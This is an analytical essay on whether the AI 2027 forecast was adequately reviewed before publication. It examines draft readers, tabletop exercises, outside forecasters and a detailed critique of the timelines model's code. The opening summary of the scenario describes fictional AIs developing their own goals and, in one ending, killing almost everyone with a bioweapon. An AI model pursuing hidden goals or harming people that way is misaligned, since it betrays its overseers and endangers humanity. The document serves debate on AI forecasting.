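# Whether the AI 2027 scenario was adequately reviewed before publication

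## What AI 2027 is, and the complaint about its review

AI 2027 is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American AI company month by month from mid-2025 to the arrival of AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work, then splits into two endings. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published it on a dedicated website on 3 April 2025, without journal peer review. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI would have a greater effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They wrote on the website that their goal was predictive accuracy and that the story was not a recommendation.

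Few forecasts of any kind reach as large an audience as *AI 2027* did. In a round-up of reactions a few weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 viewers of a single podcast interview. The text is long, and nobody knows how many visitors finished it. US Vice President JD Vance later told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Some people asked who had checked the scenario. A climate researcher raised the question in the comments on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, and the economist Tyler Cowen called for peer review.

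### The story, the supplements and the authors

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company named to avoid singling out a real firm. Through 2025 and 2026 its AIs improve mainly at writing code, and by early 2026 they speed up its progress on better algorithms by 50%. In early 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, the numbers that let anyone with enough chips run a copy. OpenBrain's AIs take over coding, then research on their own successors, and about a year after coding is automated they are far better than the best humans at every mental task. Staff notice signs that the AIs have goals of their own, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending it switches to a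 safer way of building AI, which works.

The authors call this story the scenario. With it they published five research documents, the supplements, which the AI Futures Project's *Research* page presents as the support for forecasts that the main text could not fully justify:

- The compute forecast is about chips. It supports the prediction that by 2027 companies will train AIs with a thousand times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants.
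- The timelines forecast estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineers, much faster and more cheaply.
- The takeoff forecast estimates how long the step from superhuman coder to general superintelligence will take. The authors thought about a year was plausible.
- The AI goals forecast sets out what such AIs might end up wanting, and why that may differ from what their developers intended.
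- The security forecast concerns the theft of model weights and the leaking of valuable research secrets.

The authors also released the code of the timelines model, the simulation inside the timelines forecast.

Four people wrote the content of AI 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI; Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in competitions; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text to make it engaging. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines forecast with Lifland.

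In a 2026 interview on episode 50 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Lifland described how the parts of AI 2027 fit together. The team finished much of the compute work early and used its numbers in the story. For the goals forecast, they listed hypotheses and picked the one they found most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, and Lifland said they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. By then, moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. So if a reader had found a serious fault in the timelines model shortly before publication, the team could have corrected the supplement fairly easily but would have struggled to change the story's dates.

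In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that many readers seemed to have missed the supplements, which in his view turned the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". If he was right, those readers never saw the research behind the scenario and had to trust that others had checked it.

AI 2027 is full of exact figures. In 2026, for instance, OpenBrain earns $35 billion and the world's AI draws 38 gigawatts of power at its peak. The authors did not think that each detail was likely. Lifland told AXRP that they had forced themselves to name one specific set of goals for the AIs while giving it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because any specific answer is improbable. They wrote the second ending partly so that readers would not think them surer of the first than they were. On the website, the AI Futures Project warned that the forecast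 is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that the final climb from automated engineering to superintelligence might plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. Objecting that a particular event probably won't happen would therefore be a poor criticism of the scenario. A reviewer would do better to question the underlying trends, or whether the vivid story makes its overall shape and date seem more certain than they are.

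### What the date in the title meant

The date caused more confusion than anything else in the work. The authors took 2027 as their modal year, the single year they found most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds that the thing would have happened, were later. The two come apart whenever a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities, as in this invented example:

| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
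|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 9% | 61% |
| Later or never | 39% | |

The mode here is 2027, the only year with a probability as high as 20%. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Someone with these beliefs can honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds against it at four to one.

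The AI Futures Project attributed part of the gap to shocks that could delay AI. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had a 30% chance of happening, a story that always takes the most likely next step would leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the smooth path is less likely than one with at least one shock.

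In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024, and it moved to 2028 before publication. Alexander mentioned the change in *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that launched the project on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and the AI 2027 website had a footnote about it.

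Lifland's case is more useful for judging the review. The two versions of the timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland helped build the model, but his own median was 2030, because he allowed for the model being confused, resting on a poor framework or missing important factors. He made this adjustment before anyone outside the project had published a criticism of the model, as the blogger titotal later did at length. The adjustment was sensible forecasting, but readers of the story would want to know about it, and the story didn't tell them.

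When the team released a new model in December 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers mistakenly compared its median result with the old modal year, which made the team's change of mind look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, to the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project called the comparison an error but conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. It had added a paragraph about mode and median to the front page in November 2025, but a referee with no knowledge of AI could have asked for that paragraph in March.

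Evidence since then has been mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the research speedup from AI at one leading company seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This supports the scenario's date, but it is much weaker evidence that the scenario was adequately checked, since a faulty calculation can still give the right year.

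### Three kinds of review

Peer review here means assessment before publication by experts whom an independent editor chooses. The editor did not help write the work and has little to lose if it never appears. Authors may suggest reviewers, but the editor decides whom to ask and can pick someone the authors would rather avoid. Reviewers usually stay anonymous, which lets a junior researcher tell a famous one that the central equation is wrong. On the reviewers' advice, the editor can require changes or reject the work, and the authors must answer the objections to the editor's satisfaction or take the paper elsewhere.

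Informal review has none of these procedures. Authors send a draft to readers for comment. The AI Futures Project got feedback from over a hundred people this way. Such readers can be better qualified and quicker than a journal's reviewers, and they may care more about the result. But the authors choose the readers, the readers know whose work they are criticising, and the authors can disregard any objection they find unconvincing.

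Post-publication review is public criticism of a work after it has appeared, with replies and corrections by its authors. Anybody can join in, including people no editor would have thought of. To encourage it, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast. The weakness of this kind of review is its timing, since almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, and a correction months later will not reach most of them.

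### What the climate researcher asked for

The researcher wrote that there seemed to be good evidence that scenarios like AI 2027 can damage people's mental health, and that it did not seem right that anyone could release such work without robust quality control. They were worried about the general process because scenarios of this kind seemed likely to gain influence, and they made clear that they were not calling AI 2027 itself poor.

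The researcher drew the comparison from their own field, climate science, where scientists have argued for years over how to write useful scenarios of the future. A few respectable groups have published disaster scenarios, generally after much more review than AI 2027 had, as far as the researcher could tell. Publishing one without checks by the wider community would cause a good deal of concern in that field. The researcher suggested that the authors should have to persuade a panel of experts, including critics of short AI timelines, to vouch for the work's rigour before release. A lighter option was to publish expert commentaries alongside the report, so that less informed readers could see where the real disagreements lay. Other users voted the comment down, and the researcher asked whether they objected to the proposal or to anyone's raising it.

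The point about distress is a reason to care about quality, but it does not favour any particular kind of review. As Kokotajlo pointed out in reply, a frightening forecast that has passed every check may well frighten people more. The remaining complaint, about rigour, contains three claims that need different evidence.

One complaint is that AI 2027 received too little review before publication. The number of readers is only a limited answer to this, because a hundred people could have read the story without any of them running the code. It would be more useful to know who looked closely at which parts of the work.

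Another claim is that the wrong people reviewed the scenario. The researcher wanted the panel to include sceptics and release to depend on their agreement. This claim is about the reviewers' independence and power, so adding friendly readers would not address it. But people who doubt short timelines may doubt any forecast that contains them, so a panel with a veto could block a forecast because of its conclusion rather than the quality of the work. The researcher's wording allows for this, since a sceptic can vouch for an argument's rigour and still reject its conclusion. It is harder to say whether sceptics would keep the two judgements separate in practice.

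The last claim is that readers could not see the review. The AI Futures Project thanked dozens of draft readers by name, but the list doesn't show whether each person accepted the timelines model or even looked at it. The website did print one outside opinion near the top, a warm recommendation from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Ordinary peer review would not have done much better, because most journals keep their reviewers' reports confidential and the public learns only that the paper was accepted. The researcher's lighter remedy fits this claim best. It would have needed only a few sceptics willing to write down their objections and authors willing to print them next to the story, without an editor or a veto.

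## How the drafts were checked before publication

Kokotajlo replied to the climate researcher on LessWrong that about a hundred people from AI companies, nonprofits, academia and government had commented on drafts. He named two who did not share his outlook, and said both had read a draft and liked it. One was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that human-level AI is close. The other was Dean W. Ball, a policy writer whom Kokotajlo described as closer to the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

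Kokotajlo said he did not know the literature on climate scenarios, and he did not claim that AI 2027 had received more review than they had. He thought it was "head and shoulders above everything else in terms of rigor/quality" among AI scenarios. That is a low standard by the team's own account, since Lifland told AXRP that they started the project because they saw no good scenarios that played events through to the end. Kokotajlo also liked the idea of printing sceptics' critiques next to future work and said the team might do some version of it.

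### How many people took part

The AI Futures Project published different numbers on the home page of AI 2027 and on its About page, and neither set quite matches Kokotajlo's reply.

| Where the count appears | Draft readers | Tabletop exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's reply | About 100 | None given |
| Home page | Over 100 | About 25 |
| About page | "Hundreds" | More than a dozen behind the scenario, over 30 in all |

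The exercise counts are fairly easy to reconcile. A count of 25 is consistent with "more than a dozen", and the total of over 30 may include games played too late to influence the story. The About page's figure of "hundreds of different people" is also possible if few people played more than once, since 25 games with 8 to 14 players each have 200 to 350 places.

The reader counts are harder to reconcile. On the home page, the team counted people who gave feedback, but on the About page it counted people who reviewed the text. The larger number may therefore include people who read a draft but sent no comments, though this is a guess. "Over 100" is the safer figure.

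On its About page, the AI Futures Project thanked the readers who had agreed to be named. The list has 79 people in 78 entries. Two of them also contributed to the work. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines forecast, and Tolga Bilge supplied forecasts for the supplements. The other 77 have no further credit on the page. They include the economist Anton Korinek, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and Yoshua Bengio. Ball is not on the list, which means little because readers could decline to be named.

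### Comments on the drafts

The text kept changing while the readers commented on it. Over more than a year, the team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last.

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka called the review of AI 2027 the most intense round he had seen for any big writing project. He said dozens and perhaps hundreds of people had commented across dozens of revisions in Google Docs, with many of the comments about technical disagreements. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which built the AI 2027 website, and he acknowledged a bias because he had been involved in many of the choices behind the work. He had also seen the comments, which few outsiders have. Another participant suspected that "bio anchors", Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of when AI would transform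 the world, had received better feedback. Both were giving impressions, and because the comments were private, outsiders can't count how many changed the text.

Feedback on the drafts had a few visible effects. The AI Futures Project credited Lisa Thiergart and David Abecassis with ideas and feedback early on, and Abecassis wrote an alternative branch of the story, which the website links to. But a reader who wanted to change something as basic as the date had to persuade Kokotajlo. One of his co-authors later explained that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. In hindsight, the same co-author thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' forecasts. If a co-author didn't push for this, a reader commenting on a draft was unlikely to get the date changed.

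Some critics never raised their objections with the team. One person whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project thought the title would cost the team credibility when 2027 came, but didn't say so because they expected it to have no effect. A team member replied that they were fairly confident they would have chosen a different title if they had heard the complaint. I find it hard to blame either side, but asking each reviewer for a written verdict would make such objections more likely to surface.

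CFG, a European think tank, used a more structured process for its own AI scenarios. It convened an independent group of experts and collected their views in structured feedback sessions. It also informally consulted other scenario projects, including AI 2027. This is still informal review, since CFG picked the experts. But in a structured session the organisers can ask about each part of the work, while a person who receives a long Google Doc will usually comment on whatever interests them.

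At least one of the readers the team thanked was a severe critic. Marcus wrote in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, after publication, that he had read "a little piece of it in draft". He called the finished work fiction, not science. In his view, AI 2027 simply asserted that superhuman AI would matter more than the Industrial Revolution, gave no probabilities for the steps in its story and ignored the AI field's long record of missed deadlines. He also wrote that he had liked AI 2027 at first because it drew attention to a real problem, so Kokotajlo may have reported Marcus's reaction accurately.

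Marcus tried to show how improbable the story was by supposing that it needed eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance, which gives odds of about 4 in 100 billion. This argument is weak because the steps depend on one another, since an AI that is good at research makes a better AI more likely, and because superhuman AI could arrive by many other routes. His complaint about the missing probabilities is stronger. AI 2027 could have given some, as Lifland later did for the AIs' goals, and a referee could have insisted on it.

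Bengio's recommendation on the home page was also limited. He wrote that "nobody has a crystal ball" and praised this type of work for helping people notice important questions, but he didn't endorse the date.

### The tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of companies, governments and AIs and decide what to do as events unfold. The team's version takes four hours. According to the AI Futures Project, past players have included congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

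The game begins in the scenario's April 2027, when the superhuman coder exists and China is running a stolen copy. The team chose this moment because it was the last one that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They thought major government intervention was unlikely before then, but that governments would consider extreme moves afterwards, making events much harder to predict.

Most games end with superintelligence, but they get there in different ways. Sometimes governments are slow to react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and pursues its own goals in others. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated into a third world war.

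Role-play is a reasonable way to test the scenario's politics. An author can make the White House do whatever the plot requires, but a congressional staffer playing the president may do something the author had not considered. The range of outcomes also supports the warning in AI 2027 that the later part of the scenario is one possibility among many.

The exercises could not test when a superhuman coder would arrive, though. Every game started with one in spring 2027, so a player who expected it in 2040 had no way to express that disagreement in the game. The exercises are also poor evidence of how quickly AI would advance after that point. The players began in a world where AI was already accelerating research, and a person playing an AI can only act out what people think an AI would do. Most games therefore reached superintelligence mainly because of the starting position and what the players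 and organisers believed.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

The date got some outside attention from FutureSearch, a startup that uses AI to make human forecasters more accurate. The AI Futures Project credited the company with "independent forecasting" for its research on timelines, takeoff and revenue.

FutureSearch's forecasters reached their own conclusions. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz described the group as two full-time forecasters, two contract forecasters and himself. Their median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. In the scenario, it arrives in early 2027. FutureSearch wrote a year later that the scenario had "felt farfetched to us at the time", although by then many of its specific predictions looked close to reality.

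This disagreement was public from the start. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) showed FutureSearch's predictions alongside their own in *Timelines Forecast*. This partly met the climate researcher's request, though only in a supplement.

FutureSearch was also a collaborator. It is listed on the byline of the timelines forecast, and the day after publication it issued a press release saying it had contributed "core research" to AI 2027 (FutureSearch, 2025). Referees don't normally share the credit for a paper. I doubt this biased the numbers much, given how far they were from the story's date. The bigger limitation was the task the team gave the forecasters.

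A forecasting model has parameters, which are the numbers that go in, and a structure, which is how the model combines them. Suppose a simple model adds up the time needed for three stages of progress. Its authors estimate one year, two years and one year, for a total of four, while a more cautious forecaster estimates two, three and two, for a total of seven. If the authors left out a fourth stage, both totals are too low. Asking more people to estimate the first three stages won't reveal the omission, even though the three-year disagreement makes the model look seriously tested.

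The AI 2027 team mainly wanted FutureSearch to estimate parameter values and didn't specifically ask for feedback on the modelling choices, but the forecasters formed some opinions about them. The timelines forecast used two methods. One extended the trend in the length of tasks AIs could complete, and the other started from an AI research benchmark and estimated the remaining gaps to real work. FutureSearch much preferred the benchmark method.

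All the model-based forecasts had 2027 as one of the most likely years for the superhuman coder. Schwarz accepted this result, even though his group expected a later date overall. The agreement is some evidence for the authors' choice of year if the structure was sound, but a faulty structure may have pushed everyone's results towards the same year.

### Who read the timelines write-up

The plainest account of the review came from the team in June 2025. In the LessWrong thread under blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post about titotal's critique of the timelines model, someone asked Habryka whether the draft reviews had raised titotal's main criticisms. Habryka replied that he did not know and would have to look through all the comments on about ten versions to find out. In any case, he wrote, he regarded the supplements as helpful essays and cared more about arguments over the story.

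A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the team had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but thought almost none of them had looked at it. The team had specifically asked a few people, most notably the FutureSearch forecasters, to review the timelines forecasts. Nobody had raised the criticisms that titotal later made. The team had put perhaps 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario, which it considered much more valuable.

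The figure of a hundred readers may fairly describe the review of the story, but the timelines model probably had closer to a handful of outside readers, and the best qualified of them had instructions to work on something else. The readers did not lack ability. Mowshowitz, who is thanked for reading drafts, recognised the problem once titotal had set it out, agreeing in his 2025 post that essentially all the model's parameters should have been uncertain.

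The team's defence is that the story was never based on the model. After comparing memories with Lifland, Kokotajlo explained in the same thread that they had first set the date from his own median. That median rested on general arguments about training AI agents and a crude early version of one of the methods, and they used the full model mostly as a sanity check. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the model generated the story. But Kokotajlo added that they would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible. The model was therefore one of the team's main checks on the date, though hardly anyone outside the team had reviewed it.

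The takeoff model may have been in a similar position. Kokotajlo recalled that the team worked on it until the last minute, so most draft readers cannot have seen the final version. The team member who described the review thought the takeoff model was more important than the timelines model and was surprised that critics had paid it much less attention since publication.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the authors had expected errors in their modelling and offered their bounties for that reason. By early May 2025, about five weeks after publication, Lifland had revised the timelines model in response to feedback, and his forecast had moved noticeably later.

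## What the reviewers missed in the timelines model

Eleven weeks after AI 2027 appeared, the blogger titotal examined the timelines model's code and write-up in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). He is a computational physicist who claims only some familiarity with AI, and he did the work in his spare time. The program is only about 300 lines long. Lifland read the critique for factual errors before titotal published it.

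Many people thought the authors' numbers were too optimistic, while titotal argued that the model's structure had little support and that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code. The team had not specifically asked FutureSearch's forecasters to look for either problem.

### The time-horizon method

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AIs. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds at about 80% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster figure was based on few data points.

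The simpler of the model's two methods extends this trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, which suggests how uncertain this input was. The simulation then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research. It repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random around the forecasters' best guesses, which produces a spread of dates.

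The model's dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in this model it takes 10% less. Lifland told AXRP that he gave each shape a 45% weight, with 10% for growth slower than exponential. He leaned towards the superexponential curve but wasn't sure it had much empirical support and knew other people disagreed.

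### Why the starting point hardly mattered

The authors' central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months. The next then takes 4.05 months, the one after it about 3.6, and so on. Together, the first *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. At 45 months the formula gives an infinite time horizon, and after that it stops giving meaningful values. When titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

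Lifland's threshold of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, is 80,000 times longer than a 15-minute horizon. Getting from 15 minutes to the threshold takes about 16 doublings, which last 45 × (1 − 0.9¹⁶), or about 37 months. Starting instead from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon too short for any task, adds about 36 doublings but only about 8 months.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to ten working years | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last |
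|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | About 16 | About 73 months | About 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | About 52 | About 234 months | About 45 months |

These figures leave out the speedup from AI research, which would shorten all of them.

Reddit user mambo-12345 had already tried the nanosecond start in the authors' simulation. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because more than half of the runs did not use the superexponential curve.

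The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last mattered far more than the starting horizon. The same 16 doublings take about 51 months if each is 5% shorter than the last, and about 28 months if each is 15% shorter. titotal found no explanation for the choice of 10%. The simulation used 10% in every superexponential run, although it varied many less important inputs.

Past data could not determine which curve to extrapolate. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit the data about equally well, and better than the model's own curves. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

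The authors' remaining arguments were conceptual. They suggested that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week, because the longer tasks require few extra skills. titotal doubted this for language models, because they learn from examples and short tasks have many more tutorials and worked solutions. The authors also argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But a shrinking delay makes progress between releases look faster than it is, so this point weakened their argument.

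At least one other blogger had been suspicious of the curve. In *The practical value of flawed models*, the blogger recalled taking a quick look at the code and setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, but not noticing how strange the curve was or finding many of the other problems.

### The benchmark, the graph and the speedup formula

The authors preferred their second method, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. In the write-up, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past AI scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. titotal couldn't find this calculation in the simulation code, which instead used a range of dates supplied by each forecaster. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, but Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

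titotal at first wrote that the authors had left this input out of the write-up, and he called the passage a falsehood. He then found it in a table he had overlooked. He added a correction and apologised for the word, but he still thought that readers would come away believing the curve had fed the simulation. His critique had errors of its own, then, even after Lifland had checked it.

He next examined a graph in a side note to the story, headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027", which showed a steep curve through METR's data. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the timelines model used 10%. The latest data point was at 30 minutes instead of 15, and the two earliest AI models were missing. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model had not produced the curve, which was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. A new data point that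 landed on the curve was therefore poor evidence for the model, but Alexander shared a version of the curve as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo posted a new AI model's result as consistent with it.

The last of these problems was in the formula for research speedups. The simulation assumed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast and that this multiplier would grow as AI improved. When titotal ran the formula backwards to 2022, it implied that AI progress was now 66% faster than it had been then, but Jurkovic had estimated in the write-up that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The multiplier also fell below 1 in earlier years, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

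### What Lifland conceded and what he rejected

Lifland replied on the day the critique came out, speaking for Kokotajlo as well. He apologised for the graph and agreed to drop the argument about release delays. He accepted that the write-up should have explained how the forecasters adjusted the RE-Bench dates, and he thought RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. He also agreed that the authors should have made clear that their "exponential" case became superexponential once the simulation added research speedups. He attributed the communication problems to a lack of polish.

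The AI Futures Project paid $500 to titotal and another $500 to Peter Johnson, who had earlier sent corrections privately, under its bounty scheme for errors and persuasive arguments. Such bounties probably don't attract much scrutiny. titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but he examined the model because the scenario kept spreading. His critique was almost as long as the write-up.

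Lifland would have liked more empirical validation, but he rejected the demand for it because he thought nobody could yet validate every part of a model that included all the important factors. He also defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement. When titotal fitted the curve to the RE-Bench data alone, it levelled off at a score of about 0.5, although METR's reference solutions scored 1.0. Lifland was right to reject that result, and titotal had not believed it either, but it showed that the data could not establish where AI scores would level off.

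Lifland and Kokotajlo addressed the nanosecond test in their longer *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025). They accepted the algebra but thought it was a mistake to shorten the starting horizon without also lengthening the doubling time. If doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. With the same 10% figure, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would need over 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

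This answers the nanosecond test well, although the published code did not link the two inputs. But the answer does not justify the 10% figure, which Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded they had not thought much about.

However, they now thought superexponential growth deserved more than its original 45% weight, and Lifland later told AXRP that he gave it about 90%. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at every coding task would succeed at more than 80% of tasks of any length, so its time horizon would by definition be infinite. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, the time horizon must start doubling faster at some point.

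Critics can accept all of this and still question whether the acceleration had begun by 2025 and whether 10% was the right rate, since the argument doesn't establish either. Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be without checking what his answers implied for the formula, and his estimates suggested that the authors' curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

Lifland's broadest defence was that the model was the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let readers see the reasoning behind the forecast and gave others something to improve on. In the December response, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that people have to make decisions that depend on when AI will arrive, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. These are good reasons to publish a rough model, but they don't help a reader judge how much to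 trust it. A prominent warning that many inputs were guesses would have helped. Lifland said in June that he might add one, but he worried that some readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative.

In June, Lifland wrote that the team had not had time to look closely at the critique of the speedup formula, and that the size of the speedup seemed reasonable. By December the team had found a bug. Lifland had meant the formula to interpolate only the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus one, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway between a multiplier of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, while the intended formula gave 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. The simulation's estimate of AI's speedup had therefore been far too high in the middle years.

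Fixing the bug moved the median arrival of the superhuman coder back by about nine months. All the corrections from titotal and Johnson, with a few small ones from the team, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland had first written that the critique would not significantly move his overall median, then edited the comment to say it plausibly would.

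### How far the story depended on the model

A 30% chance still makes 2027 a plausible year for a superhuman coder to arrive, which is all the scenario required. The errors mattered more to readers who took the model as evidence that one would probably arrive by then.

Habryka thought critics were giving the model too much importance. He compared it to a rough estimate a blogger makes halfway through a post to check that an idea isn't crazy. He thought the curve-fitting had probably shaped the beliefs of almost no one involved, and wondered whether AI 2027 would have been better without the supplements. Another participant in the discussion replied that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the story.

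Kokotajlo thought Habryka's account was somewhat accurate but understated the research. The team had written the story and the supplements in parallel, editing both over months. He said each supplement related to the story differently.

| Supplement | Effect on the story, by Kokotajlo's account |
|---|---|
| Compute | The team put its results directly into the story |
| AI goals | Early versions largely decided what the story's AIs wanted |
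| Security | It supported the theft of the model weights and informed other details, such as cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | It supplied milestones and research speeds, but was mostly a sanity check on the pace |
| Timelines | It was mostly a sanity check on a date the team had already chosen |

Habryka's description therefore fits the timelines model fairly well and the compute and goals forecasts badly. Even the timelines model had some influence, though. Lifland says it was a significant part of why Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before publication. That version contained the speedup bug, which made its forecast dates for AI too early. A corrected model might have moved him further and given the team a stronger reason to rewrite the story around a later date. The team had already considered setting the story about a year later and decided against it, partly because the implications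 would have stayed the same.

### The forecasts since publication

Lifland's revised model of May 2025 gave a median arrival date of 2029 or 2030 for the superhuman coder, depending on the method. Titotal acknowledged that the revision allowed the 10% figure to vary, but thought most of his objections still applied.

In December 2025 the team replaced the model. The new one forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

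The forecasts reversed direction in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median to mid-2028 and reported that Lifland had moved his to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so both men shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, though this threshold was still a matter of judgement.

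By August the team had less confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". They said that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreements about superexponential growth could lead to vastly different dates. This is close to what titotal had argued 14 months earlier. The team now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. It first subtracted one from the speedup multiplier, which the 2025 code had failed to do.

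The November forecasts, which predicted that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive in 2027, were based on a different kind of evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. They also now put the chance of an AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

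This last forecast has already met resistance. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait often argue that AI will struggle to collect the data it needs in other fields, and METR's report has no evidence on that.

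Even if AI 2027 turns out to be right about 2027, that will tell us little about the quality of its review. The original model, which contained a known bug, gave a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of that year, and the corrected model gave 30%. These forecasts are close enough that either outcome would barely distinguish the models. The arrival of a superhuman coder by then would favour the faulty model by less than two to one, while its absence would favour the corrected model by about 1.6 to one.

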